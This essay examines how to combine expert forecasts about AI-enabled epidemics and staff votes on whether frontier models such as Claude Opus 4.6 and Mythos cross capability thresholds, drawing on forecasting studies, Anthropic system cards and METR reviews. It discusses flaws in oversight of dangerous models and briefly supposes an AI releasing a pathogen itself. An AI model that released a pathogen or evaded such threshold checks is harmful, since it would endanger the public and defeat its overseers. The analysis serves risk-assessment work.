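Judging whether a new AI model could lead to an epidemic takes several kinds of knowledge. Biosecurity specialists know what stops attackers today, such as the difficulty of growing a virus or ordering its DNA without attracting attention. Machine learning researchers know what models can do and how quickly they improve. Superforecasters are practised at estimating probabilities from base rates, which are how often similar things have happened before. An expert in one of these areas may be guessing about the other two.

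Some parts of the question fall outside the expertise of all three groups. People who study terrorism are better placed to judge how many people would attempt an attack, and whether governments will require safeguards is a political question. AI researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

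### Biologists and forecasters in 2025

For its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The study also included 22 superforecasters, who had done well in geopolitical tournaments. All participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, both unconditionally and under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

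| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row is for a scenario in which AI companies stop people from getting around their models' refusals and the law requires DNA synthesis companies to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

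The institute summarised each group by its median and described the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. Its chart gives a 95% range for each expert median, which is easy to mistake for the range of opinion. In a group of 46, such a range typically runs from about the 16th-lowest answer to the 16th-highest, so it leaves out 30 people's answers. Two groups can have similar medians even when the people within each disagree by factors of a hundred or more, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did.

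The panel had no separate group of machine learning researchers, and its clearest error was about AI progress, the part of the question furthest from the participants' own fields. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did. The panel's median forecast of 0.3% seems to depend on that mistake. If one person consistently gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability arrives, they could give it at most a 20% chance of arriving, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, but they suggest the panel thought the capability unlikely.

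### Eleven reviewers of one model

Righetti instead asked specialists and superforecasters to review one model. The six experts worked on subjects such as unconventional weapons, biosecurity policy and AI for biology, and Righetti deliberately included people who had published different views. The reviewers read a draft of the report, gave ranges for every parameter and saw the risk their figures implied. They then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's result, and could revise it after seeing a summary of the other reviewers' answers.

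| Annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker (90% range) | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

Without the AI system, the experts' median was twice the whole panel's, so the superforecasters' median must have been 0.1% or lower. Yet the median superforecaster expected a larger share of people to attempt an attack than Righetti did. So a group can be less worried overall but more worried about one step. Righetti found that the uncertainty within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups.

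The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which weakens their agreement with Righetti as evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose the five superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its 2025 study, so the two studies are not independent. In the 2025 study's scenario closest to Righetti's, the median rose from 0.3% to about 2%. Righetti suggests that the institute's estimates differ from his partly because the institute counted laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out.

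Righetti took separate medians of the reviewers' 5% points, best estimates and 95% points. The resulting range shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was, but not how much the reviewers disagreed. Medians of different quantities can also change by different proportions. The experts' median risk estimate tripled with the AI system, while their median estimate of expected yearly deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

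### Superforecasters are not always the calmer group

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 separately for AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people using AI as a weapon.

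The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

The gap between the groups on biological risks also depends on the question. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares superforecasters with 14 biorisk experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The first four rows below come from that tournament and the last from the 2026 panel.

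| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2100 | 10.25% | 4% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people | 0.85% | 1% |
| Expected bioweapon attacks killing over 100,000 by 2050 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Major harm event from AI by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The experts' estimate is a hundred times the superforecasters' in the first row, but the superforecasters' estimates are higher in the last three. Including superforecasters may therefore raise a pooled estimate rather than lower it, and a correction measured on one question may move the estimate in the wrong direction on another.

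### Forty specialists and ten forecasters

Suppose 40 specialists have a median of 1% and 10 forecasters have a median of 0.1%. If the analyst treats each person as giving their group's median and weights everyone equally, the linear pool is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1%, or 0.82%. If each group gets half the weight instead, the pool is 0.55%. If the organisers had recruited 10 specialists and 40 forecasters with the same opinions, weighting each person equally would give 0.28%, while weighting each group equally would still give 0.55%.

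People within each group will also disagree. Suppose 30% of each group give a tenth of their group's median, 40% give the median and 30% give ten times the median.

| | One pool of 50 | Equal weight per group | One pool, head counts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool of group medians | 0.82% | 0.55% | 0.28% |
| Log pool of group medians | 0.63% | 0.32% | 0.16% |
| Linear pool of all answers | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.96% |
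| Log pool of all answers | 0.65% | 0.32% | 0.16% |

Averaging everyone's answers instead of the group medians more than triples the linear pool's estimate, a larger change than reweighting the groups produces. An analyst who reports "equal weight per group" without saying how each group's figure was calculated has left out the more important choice.

In real studies, the number of people in each group mostly reflects who was available, so weighting everyone equally in a single pool gives the groups shares that nobody chose as a judgment of whom to trust. Superforecasters would have 32% of the weight in such a pool for the 2025 study, 39% for Parry and colleagues' forecasters, and 86% for the tournament's first survey on engineered pathogens, which 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed.

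Errors shared within each group are a good reason to give the groups equal weight. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of 0.6, the formula for the effective number of experts makes 40 specialists worth 1.64 independent ones and 10 forecasters worth 1.56. If individuals in both groups are equally accurate and the two groups' errors are unrelated, the specialists should get 51% of the weight. With no correlation within the groups, the specialists should get 80%, their share of a single pool of all 50 experts.

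But when each group gets equal weight, the result depends on how the analyst divides the experts. Dividing the 40 specialists into biosecurity and laboratory groups, each with a median of 1%, raises the result from 0.55% to 0.70%. The 27 experts in the 2025 study who claimed both kinds of expertise would not clearly belong in any one group. Members of small groups also get more weight than members of large ones. Suppose A, B and C in the running panel are superforecasters, D is a specialist and E is the only machine learning researcher. E then gets a third of the weight instead of a fifth, and the linear pool rises from 2.28% to 3.7%.

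Reporting each group's forecasts separately avoids these choices and can show what the groups disagree about. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of people into average yearly risks. For 2030 to 2050, the experts' figure is 0.35% and the superforecasters' is 0.06%. For 2050 to 2100, both are 0.05%. The groups disagree mostly about the next few decades, which a single pooled figure for the century would hide. But a regulator with a threshold still has to decide how to use the two numbers, and may average them informally without recording the weights.

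### Giving each group the part it knows

The analyst can also ask each group only about its own subject. Machine learning researchers estimate the chance that a capability arrives by a certain date, and specialists estimate the risk with and without it. If C means that the capability arrives,

P(attack) = P(C) × P(attack given C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(attack without C).

Suppose the researchers give the capability a 60% chance, and the specialists put the annual risk at 1.5% with it and 0.2% without it. The total annual risk is (0.6 × 1.5%) + (0.4 × 0.2%) = 0.90% + 0.08% = 0.98%. An analyst who multiplied only the first two figures would leave out the 0.08% from the case without the capability. The total would cross the 1% threshold if the researchers said 62% instead of 60%.

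When a capability comes in degrees, the same method needs a risk estimate for each degree. For a repeat of the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.3% if 5% of novices with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Someone who gave those results chances of 70%, 20% and 10% would get an overall outbreak risk of 0.48%.

Splitting the question would have helped with the 2025 study's clearest error, though perhaps only a little. Even the domain experts in the 2022 tournament assigned an average probability of only about 25% to the AI results that later occurred.

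The two groups also need a capability that both understand. Machine learning researchers can forecast a score on a written virology test, but specialists may not know what that score implies for an attack. Specialists can say more about what would follow if a tenth of science graduates could synthesise influenza, but few machine learning researchers know how to forecast that capability. Somebody has to work out what test scores imply about laboratory ability, and existing studies help only partly. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans made with and without language models and found no significant difference in their viability. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the RAND study scored whole plans and did not estimate the chance of success at each stage.

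### How errors pass along the chain

When an analyst multiplies two estimates, their errors, measured as ratios, multiply too. Suppose machine learning researchers are typically off by a factor of two about the chance of a capability, and biosecurity specialists by a factor of ten about the risk it would bring. If their errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 11, because the squares of the errors add on a log scale: √(0.69² + 2.30²) = 2.40, and e^2.40 is about 11. Even if the researchers' estimate were perfect, the product would still typically be off by a factor of ten. If both groups always err in the same direction, perhaps because they trust the same exaggerated benchmark, the typical error is a factor of 20.

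A probability can't exceed 100%, which limits some of these errors. If a capability arrives after researchers gave it a 60% chance, the first term grows by two-thirds, compared with twentyfold if they gave it 5%. Their forecasts matter most while a capability still seems unlikely. Once it has arrived, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the attack.

The quantities can also depend on each other. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the capability has a 90% chance of arriving and would bring an annual risk of 2.5%, because other tools useful to attackers would improve as well. If it is slow, the figures are 30% and 0.5%. The overall annual risk is the average of 2.25% (90% of 2.5%) and 0.15% (30% of 0.5%), which is 1.2%. Multiplying the average chance, 60%, by the average risk, 1.5%, gives only 0.9%, because it ignores that the capability is more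 likely to arrive when it is more dangerous. If fast progress instead brought strong safeguards, so that the two risks were swapped, the correct figure would be 0.6%.

Specialists could allow for this by answering 2.0% instead of 1.5%, since fast progress would be more likely if the capability arrived. But then they would have to judge AI progress, which the analyst was trying to spare them. The analyst can avoid this by asking them for the risk in each world separately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's slow and rapid scenarios work this way, and machine learning researchers could estimate the chance of each scenario.

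Similar errors arise when estimates for the steps of an attack are multiplied together. Suppose 1% of graduates could make a virus and 10% of all graduates could avoid being caught. Multiplying suggests that 0.1% could do both. But Righetti warned reviewers that the few who succeed in the laboratory may be unusually skilled and determined. If 40% of them could avoid being caught, the correct figure is 0.4%. One reviewer replied that the two steps were "too intertwined" to estimate this way. The problem is worse when different people judge each step, because the person estimating the second may not have thought about who gets past the first.

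Splitting the question also means that no participant is responsible for the total. Righetti guards against this by asking for a final estimate, and an analyst could ask every group for one after showing them the product of the separate estimates. A large mismatch between the two shows that someone has left something out. For example, the tournament's biorisk experts gave a median forecast of zero bioweapon attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050, but an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by then. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself.

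### Should superforecasters have the last word?

Unlike the other groups, superforecasters have a long record of giving probabilities that roughly match how often events happen. They may also have less stake in the answer. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. In the tournament, 44% of experts had spent over 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Superforecasters' skill may also apply to unprecedented events, because parts of those events can have precedents. Nobody has seen an AI-enabled epidemic, but there are records of how often people with extreme beliefs turn to violence.

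However, that record comes mostly from short-term questions, and Williams leaves open which group to trust on longer-term ones. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting the novices' laboratory results but worse on the AI test results, so a record in one area doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. Geopolitical tournaments also provide little evidence of whether someone can tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

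Base rates are of limited help when an event has never happened. The tournament's participants disagreed about whether to count only confirmed bioweapon attacks or also attempts and suspected attacks. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most bioweapon questions. Any figure above zero had to come from judgment.

Forecasters must rely heavily on judgment even when they have a long historical record. Several teams calculated that the history of natural epidemics implied a 20% to 24% chance that one would kill over 1% of humanity by 2100. The median superforecaster estimated about 3.6%, and the median biorisk expert about 8%. Participants who went below the base rate most often cited advances in medicine and disease control. If those advances explain most of the superforecasters' reduction, their estimate depends more on their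 view of medicine, which specialists should know more about, than on the base rate.

Superforecasters are a sensible choice for estimating how many people would attempt an attack, if they can see the terrorism records, and for checking whether a chain of estimates implies more past attacks than occurred. They have no comparable advantage in judging whether a model's laboratory advice would work. If superforecasters give a much lower total than the specialists, the analyst can ask both groups for their figures at each step. Disagreement about how many people would try is a reason to lean towards the superforecasters, while disagreement about laboratory success is a reason to lean towards the specialists or run another trial.

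## How should yes-or-no verdicts on a danger threshold be combined?

A company deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold often asks people for a yes-or-no verdict instead of a probability. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given better tools and supporting software. One of the company's thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate such a researcher's work. The model had already passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on the survey, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

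Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with such improvements, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their verdicts, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

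### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises both the survey and Anthropic's use of it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if every respondent chose that answer, their estimates could be anywhere below 50%.

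Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought people might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in conversation than in a survey. One-sided follow-up distorts the count even without pressure. Suppose one in five people would change their answer when questioned further, whichever answer they first gave. Following up with all 16 people would turn the five alarms into about six, because one of the five would withdraw their alarm and about two of the other eleven would raise one. Following up with only the five would leave four alarms.

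One of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

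The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers too. The survey opened by telling staff that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR's earlier trials with software developers also led it to doubt that people accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model largely automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions.

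### One yes out of 18, and a scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it did not have those discussions.

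By then Anthropic's threshold was a model that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Staff estimated that the model multiplied their productivity by about four (the geometric mean of their answers). Anthropic calculated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. The verdict therefore relied on a conversion from productivity to progress that the survey had not asked about. Anthropic says the verdict rested mainly on the qualitative judgment of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work.

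Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's uplift for biological and chemical weapons from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). It would treat a median of at least 2 as a meaningful sign that the model could help make known weapons. It would treat a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a sign that the model might help make new ones. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

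Such ratings can diverge widely, as in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was again 2. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons or the one for automated AI research. It treated the model as capable of helping with known weapons because it could not rule this out.

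### Can a larger panel be worse?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority can be trusted. Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is 70%, a majority of three people is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If p is below one half, larger groups are less likely to be right. If p is 40%, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

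When dangers are rare, experts can meet this condition on average but fail it on the dangerous models. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and each expert recognises 40% of the dangerous models and clears 99% of the safe ones. Each expert is right 96% of the time, but a majority vote of nine such experts misses 73% of the dangerous models, and a majority vote of 101 misses about 98%.

The members must also be answering the same question, and at least some of Anthropic's five evidently were not. Each member needs separate evidence too, which experts on AI risk often lack.

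### Three votes out of nine

The weight of an expert's vote should depend on how often the expert calls safe models dangerous and dangerous models safe. Treated as evidence, the vote multiplies the odds of danger by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of dangerous models that get that vote from the expert divided by the share of safe models that do.

Suppose three of nine experts vote "dangerous" and six vote "safe", their errors are independent, and before the vote the model was as likely to be dangerous as safe. If each expert flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 70% of safe ones, each "dangerous" vote multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and each "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. The odds become 2.67³ × 0.286⁶, about 0.01, so the chance of danger is about 1%.

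If the experts are instead reluctant to raise alarms, each flagging 40% of dangerous models and clearing 99% of safe ones, each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 40 and each vote to clear multiplies them by 0.61. The odds become about 3,170 to 1, a probability of over 99.9%.

| Votes for "dangerous" out of nine | Chance of danger, sensitive experts | Chance of danger, strict experts |
|---|---|---|
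| 0 | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 99.97% |
| 5 | 47% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 89% | over 99.99% |

The same three votes therefore support opposite verdicts, and the count alone can't show which is right. Seed questions would supply the missing error rates, but some would have to be about models known to be dangerous.

If METR is right that Opus 4.6 was not close to the threshold, about five of the 16 first answers in Anthropic's survey were false alarms. That suggests a clearance rate of 69%, almost the same as the sensitive experts'. But no one knows how many of the 16 respondents would have recognised a model that could do the job.

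Experts on one panel can also differ in accuracy. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved that the most accurate rule for independent voters weights each vote by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the factors above. An expert who is right with probability p, whatever the truth is, gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.20 for an expert who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the better expert should outvote five of the weaker ones.

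Anthropic had to make this kind of choice without knowing the error rates. Its earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6 it deliberately included other staff, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it. Counting every answer equally treats the two groups as equally good judges.

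### Error rates without an answer key

Medical researchers often have to evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing for certain who is ill. If the same judges or tests assess many cases, researchers can still estimate error rates from the patterns of agreement.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) and applied it to anaesthetists' assessments of patients. The analyst first treats the most common verdict on each case as the truth and measures each judge's errors against it. The analyst then uses those error rates to estimate how likely each possible answer is for every case, recalculates the error rates from these estimates, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

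Sui Hui and Stephen Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that two tests can be enough if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of illness. The six unknowns are the two rates of illness and two error rates for each test. Each population provides three independent figures, since the shares of people with each of the four possible pairs of results must add up to 100%. Together, the two populations provide enough figures to find all six unknowns, provided that each test's error rates are the same in both.

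Fabio Parisi and colleagues described a simpler method in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2014). The analyst codes each vote as +1 or −1 and calculates the covariance of each pair of judges' votes, which measures how strongly they vary together across the cases. If half the cases are positive, this covariance equals the product of the two judges' skills. A judge's skill is their accuracy on positive cases plus their accuracy on negative cases, minus one.

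Suppose the covariances are 0.24 for judges 1 and 2, 0.12 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.08 for judges 2 and 3. Judge 1's skill squared is 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08, or 0.36, which makes the skill 0.6 and the accuracy 80%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 70% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3. If positive cases are rarer than negative ones, all the covariances shrink by the same factor, so the judges' ranking stays the same.

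All three methods assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, so experts who copy the same mistaken source would look skilled. The methods must also assume that most judges do better than chance, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with every pooled verdict reversed.

A panel that votes once on one model can't use any of these methods, because it produces only a single count. Three votes out of nine are equally likely if the model is dangerous and experts flag a third of dangerous models, or if it is safe and they flag a third of safe models. The surprisingly popular rule avoids this problem by also using experts' predictions of the vote, but it requires assumptions about what they believed beforehand.

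Combining surveys of successive models would help only if the same people judged all of them against the same threshold. Anthropic surveyed different numbers of staff and has changed the threshold. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new weapons. And if every model in the series was safe, the votes could not show how often the experts recognise a dangerous one.

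Checking past alarms has the same gap, because it can uncover false alarms but not misses. Some Anthropic staff claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When the company investigated, it found the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. It acknowledged that looking only at positive claims made its sample selective. Finding misses requires checking cases in which nobody raised an alarm.

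A more practical plan is to have the same experts judge whether a model can complete each of, say, 50 research tasks. Some answers would be yes and others no, and many could be tested. But this would measure the experts' error rates on tasks, which might differ from their error rates on the threshold.

### One alarm, a majority or everyone

A company can also decide in advance how many alarms it will take for it to act. The right number depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the company should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%.

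Suppose one in ten comparable models is dangerous and the nine experts vote independently. For each rule, the table gives the share of dangerous models missed, the share of safe models flagged, and the average loss per model, where a false alarm counts as 1.

| Safeguards required if | Sensitive: misses | Sensitive: false alarms | Sensitive: cost | Strict: misses | Strict: false alarms | Strict: cost |
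|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anyone says "dangerous" | under 0.001% | 96% | 0.86 | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| at least four do | 0.3% | 27% | 0.27 | 48% | under 0.001% | 4.8 |
| a majority do | 2.0% | 9.9% | 0.28 | 73% | under 0.001% | 7.3 |
| all nine do | 87% | 0.002% | 8.7 | 99.97% | under 0.001% | 10.0 |

Requiring unanimity before acting is the worst rule for both strict and sensitive experts. Acting on a single alarm works best with strict experts, but with sensitive experts it flags nearly every safe model. For sensitive experts, requiring four alarms works best. So even if missing a danger would do great harm, that alone doesn't justify acting on one alarm.

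The single-alarm rule also flags more safe models as panels grow. With 272 strict experts, it would flag more than 93% of them. Anthropic's rule for new weapons avoids this by requiring the top rating, a 4, from a third of the experts. But if a model had the capability and each expert had a 30% chance of giving it a 4, a panel of 12 would reach the required four ratings only about half the time. A panel of three, like the chemistry experts in September, would have to be unanimous.

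People may also vote differently when they know the rule. If one alarm is enough, an expert's vote changes the outcome only when the other eight have all cleared the model. An expert with mild suspicions who realizes this may decide that the other eight are probably right and not raise the alarm. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied the reverse case, in which one juror can block a conviction. They found that requiring juries to be unanimous can lead to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, because jurors reason from what the others must have concluded.

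### When the parts contradict the whole

Many thresholds have several parts. Under the policy Anthropic applied in September, a model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Suppose three experts vote on each part and on the threshold as a whole.

| | Replaces research staff? | Accelerates progress dramatically? | Threshold met? |
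|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority rejects both parts and accepts the whole. Changing the voting rule can't fully solve this problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all voters alike, decide every question in the same way using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group verdicts.

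A company therefore has to choose whether experts vote on each part of a threshold or on the whole. Suppose a threshold is met if either of two parts is true, and nine experts are each right 70% of the time about each part, independently. If neither part is true, a vote on the whole wrongly declares the threshold met 52% of the time, compared with 19% if the company derives the verdict from votes on the parts. If exactly one part is true, a vote on the whole correctly declares the threshold met 98% of the time, compared with 91% for votes on the parts. Voting on the whole is therefore more cautious for this kind of threshold. Voting on the parts is more cautious when a model must meet every condition, as with Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which requires significant help with both obtaining and using them.

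Verdicts from November 2026 show why it matters which part of a threshold an expert has judged. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In June, METR (2026) had judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Both findings are about replacing researchers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own document on Mythos 5.2, also concluded that the model did not meet the company's threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones.

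As Zinner points out, both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's reviewers had warned in the spring that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. For example, AI could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. A panel asked only whether models can replace researchers could have been right about every model and still missed a crossing of the threshold.

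### What votes leave out

Much of the trouble comes from turning probabilities into votes. Suppose each of the three experts in the table votes yes to anything they consider more likely than not. Expert 1 gives replacement 60%, acceleration 10% and both together 5%, so the chance of at least one is 65%. Expert 2 gives the same figures with the two parts swapped. Expert 3 gives each part 10% and both together 5%, so the chance of at least one is 15%. The linear pool is 27% for each part and 48% for the threshold as a whole. These figures are consistent with each other, and they show that the experts voted 2–1 in favour even though their average probability was just below one half.

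A vote on a threshold also ignores how far each expert's estimate is from it. If the five invented experts vote on whether the annual chance of an attack is at least 1%, D and E say yes and the majority says no. Majority voting here is the same as checking whether the median estimate, 0.3%, reaches the threshold. Acting when any one expert says yes is the same as checking the highest estimate, E's 10%, and requiring unanimity is the same as checking the lowest, A's 0.01%. A higher estimate from E would change none of these verdicts. That protects the panel from an expert who exaggerates, but also prevents it from responding to one who has found strong evidence.

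The choice of cut-off can cause the worst errors. If the survey asked whether an attack was more likely than not, as Anthropic's survey asked about replacing a researcher, all five experts would say no, even though their average estimate is more than twice the danger threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. An analyst can later convert percentages into votes at any cut-off, but can't recover the percentages from votes alone.

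## When should a decision use the spread of opinion instead of a pooled number?

An analyst can also give a regulator all five experts' percentages without combining them. Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) and M. Granger Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argue against pooling when experts hold different models of how the world works. An average can then match no expert's view and hide important differences between them.

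Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to license an AI system for ten years. The annual estimates from A, B, C and D imply a chance of between 0.1% and 10% of at least one attack in that time, and E's implies 65%. The average of these ten-year chances is 16%, which matches none of the experts' estimates. Averaging the annual chances first and then calculating the ten-year chance gives 21%. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against feeding combined judgments into a model whose output is not proportional to its inputs. Running the model separately for each expert avoids the problem.

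Morgan also points out that organisers choose a panel to cover the main schools of thought, not to sample a population as a pollster would. The fact that four of the five experts gave estimates of 1% or less may therefore reflect only whom the organisers invited.

Pooled distributions can show such divisions. In *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, doctors estimated how many infants with bronchiolitis would need hospital care with and without a drug treatment. Weighting the doctors equally produced curves with several peaks, which the study presents as a record of differing beliefs rather than a consensus. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, which concerns river restoration, suggests keeping divergent judgments separate and testing how each affects the assessment.

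The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) adds that combining judgments presumes the truth lies somewhere among them. No weighted average of the five estimates can exceed 10%, so a pooled number will be too low if the true risk is higher than that. Showing the regulator all five estimates doesn't solve this problem either.

### Where the choice flips

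Defenders of pooling can reply that the regulator has to choose, and any choice implicitly weights the experts' opinions. To work out those weights, we need to know the probability at which one option becomes better than the other.

Expected harm is the probability of an attack times the damage it would do. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and safeguards cost $90 million a year and prevent 90% of attacks. At an annual probability p, the safeguards prevent an expected p × $9 billion of damage a year. They are worth having if that exceeds $90 million, so

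break-even probability = cost of safeguards / (damage × share of attacks prevented) = $90 million / $9 billion = 1%.

The safeguards are worth $205 million a year under the linear pool of 2.28% and $29 million under the log pool of 0.32%. At a cost of $90 million, they are therefore worth buying under the linear pool but not under the log pool. If they cost $20 million, the break-even probability would be 0.22%, and they would be worth buying under both pools. At $300 million, neither pool would justify buying them, because the break-even probability would be 3.3%. The choice between these two pools matters only if the safeguards cost between $29 million and $205 million. An analyst who works out the break-even probability first may not need to argue about pooling.

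A regulator who looks at all five estimates and declines the $90 million safeguards is acting as if the chance were below 1%. If the other four experts get equal weights, E's weight must be less than about 7%. E can challenge a stated weight of 5% more easily than a regulator who says only that the panel was divided. This is a good reason to state the weights, but the experts' report can still show every estimate and leave the weighting to the regulator.

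### Deciding without an average

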